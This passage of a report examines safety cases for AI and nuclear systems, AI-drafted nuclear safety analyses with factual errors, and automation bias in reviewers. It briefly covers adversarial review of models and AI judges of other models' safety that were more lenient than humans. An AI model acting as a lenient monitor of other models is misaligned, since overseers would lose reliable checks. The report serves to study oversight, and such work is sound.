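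The York researchers reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They use "paper safety" for a document that only confirms what its authors already believed. They are right in principle, but the Nimrod safety case became a paperwork exercise in an industry that already knew the method, so knowing the method is not enough. A possible remedy in AI, which the Nimrod's reviewers lacked, is to let a reviewer pick a few claims at random and rerun the tests behind them, which makes it risky for an author to leave out bad results.

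### Leveson's case for trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the goal of a safety case because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She argues that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does by starting from possible accidents and working back to their causes.

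Her approach suits AI well because a reviewer with access to the model can attack it as well as the argument. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case applied a similar approach to the written argument and found counterexamples that the original lacked. Clymer and colleagues had earlier suggested that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. The York researchers object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. That history is a reason to be careful with the term "risk case", but it doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless.

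However, a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A reviewer with five days will also find less than one with five months. Reviewers who attack a system therefore still need the developer's written reasons for considering it safe, to decide where a short attack would be most informative.

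### The case for rough justifications now

Others worry that requiring engineering standards would delay any safeguards. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2024, before he joined Anthropic, about if-then commitments, in which a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if its models reach a certain ability. He argued that companies should start with rough versions and improve them through use, because mature standards might arrive after the dangerous models do. AI companies release new models every few months, so they don't have the decades that nuclear regulators had to refine their rules.

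Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports him. Its survey of 16 staff was weak evidence, but publishing it allowed METR to identify the faults, and by the autumn METR had far better access to the company. If Anthropic had waited until it could write a rigorous justification, outsiders would have had nothing to criticise.

But learning from mistakes is a good policy only while the mistakes are survivable, and Anthropic had already released the model when METR found the faults. The need for speed also doesn't justify leaving out reasons. A developer can write in an hour that its main evidence is a small survey and that it would change its mind if the model completed a particular task. This justification would be rough, but a reviewer could check it.

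### Justifications drafted by AI

Nuclear engineers have begun to use language models to write safety justifications. Nuclearn, a US company that sells AI software to nuclear plants, wants to automate reviews under 50.59. *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, a slide deck by its chief executive, Bradley Fox, describes software that splits the first step, checking whether the rule applies, into more than 20 smaller steps and over 80 requests to a language model. Fox considers this step and screening ready for use, but full evaluations are still difficult because they need background knowledge and sometimes new calculations. These are a vendor's claims, and the slides give no error rates.

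The division between easy and hard tasks is worrying because AI would take over screening, the stage where mistakes are hardest for outsiders to see. By Fox's rough count, plants do ten screenings for every full evaluation, and changes that screen out don't appear in the reports that licensees send to the NRC.

In one error Fox describes, Claude Opus 4.1 produced four screening questions, when he says the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline has only two. But the four questions were about equipment, procedures, methods of evaluation and tests, all of which the rule covers, so the mistake seems to be mostly one of format. An unsupported "no" to the right question would be more serious and harder for a reviewer to spot.

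Nuclearn's software also includes an AI agent, called an "independent verifier", that checks the analysis for oversights. It may catch slips, as engineers do when they check their own work. But if it uses the same model and searches the same documents as the agent that wrote the analysis, both will overlook any document missing from the search.

A trial at Idaho National Laboratory provides more detail. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used software based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to draft one chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter described a real test facility containing a hypothetical small gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the draft found several kinds of error:

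- It described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other types of reactor.
- It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can host at most 20.
- It often repeated the requirements for a section, or summarised what the section should contain, instead of supplying the content. These passages were restatements on a larger scale.

In a separate comparison, the software gave the containment's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, nearly twice the 5,500 in the design document. A reviewer reading only the draft would have no reason to doubt the higher figure. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the right limit. Sonnet also cited a document and section number for each technical fact, so a reviewer could have checked the limit quickly. The comparison covered only one section, but it suggests that the GPT-4o results are weak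 evidence of what current models can do.

The analysts estimated that the GPT-4o draft would still halve the time needed to write the document, but nobody measured this. Sinha Roy and colleagues also warn that the output is "not reproducible", since the same instructions can produce different text each time. Differences in wording matter less than this suggests, because a reviewer needs to reproduce only the conclusion from the evidence, and two engineers would also describe the same pump differently. The greater difficulty is that an engineer who signs an AI draft may not know why a particular sentence is there. If a reviewer can't follow the reasoning from the record, there may be no originator to ask.

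### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

AI can also weaken the review itself through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of looking for information independently. Stein (2026), of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, reviews the evidence for this bias in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. Most of it comes from medicine and aviation. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is still limited because few regulators use AI for safety assessment.

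In one large randomised study of US clinicians, an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added to the biased model's answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a significant improvement. Written reasons may therefore fail to protect a reviewer, because a wrong answer with a fluent explanation can persuade people who might have got it right on their own.

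A nuclear reviewer has months to think, while a clinician may have minutes. Stein expects the extra time to help, but he also expects reviewers to check less as they get used to a tool that is usually right. Suppose, hypothetically, that engineers make errors in 10% of 1,000 justifications and reviewers catch 90% of them, which leaves 10 undetected. If an AI model makes errors in only 5%, but reviewers who have come to trust it catch just 30% of them, 35 go undetected, even though the model made half as many errors as the engineers.

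Extra reviewers may not solve this. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result, but having to follow procedures did not have the same effect.

The international testing exercise may have had this problem too. In addition to the hacking tasks, it included tests in which AI models judged whether other models had behaved safely. The two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. But the annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, and if those verdicts influenced them, the disagreement rates would have been higher had they worked alone.

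Even if a reviewer meets every formal test of independence, their agreement with an AI's conclusion is weaker evidence that it is right if they read it before forming their own. Stein recommends that reviewers form a view before they see the AI's output, that they be able to trace each of its statements to the underlying evidence, and that organisations regularly carry out reviews without the AI so that people keep their skills. These steps take some of the time that AI was supposed to save, so a regulator short of experienced staff will be tempted to skip them.
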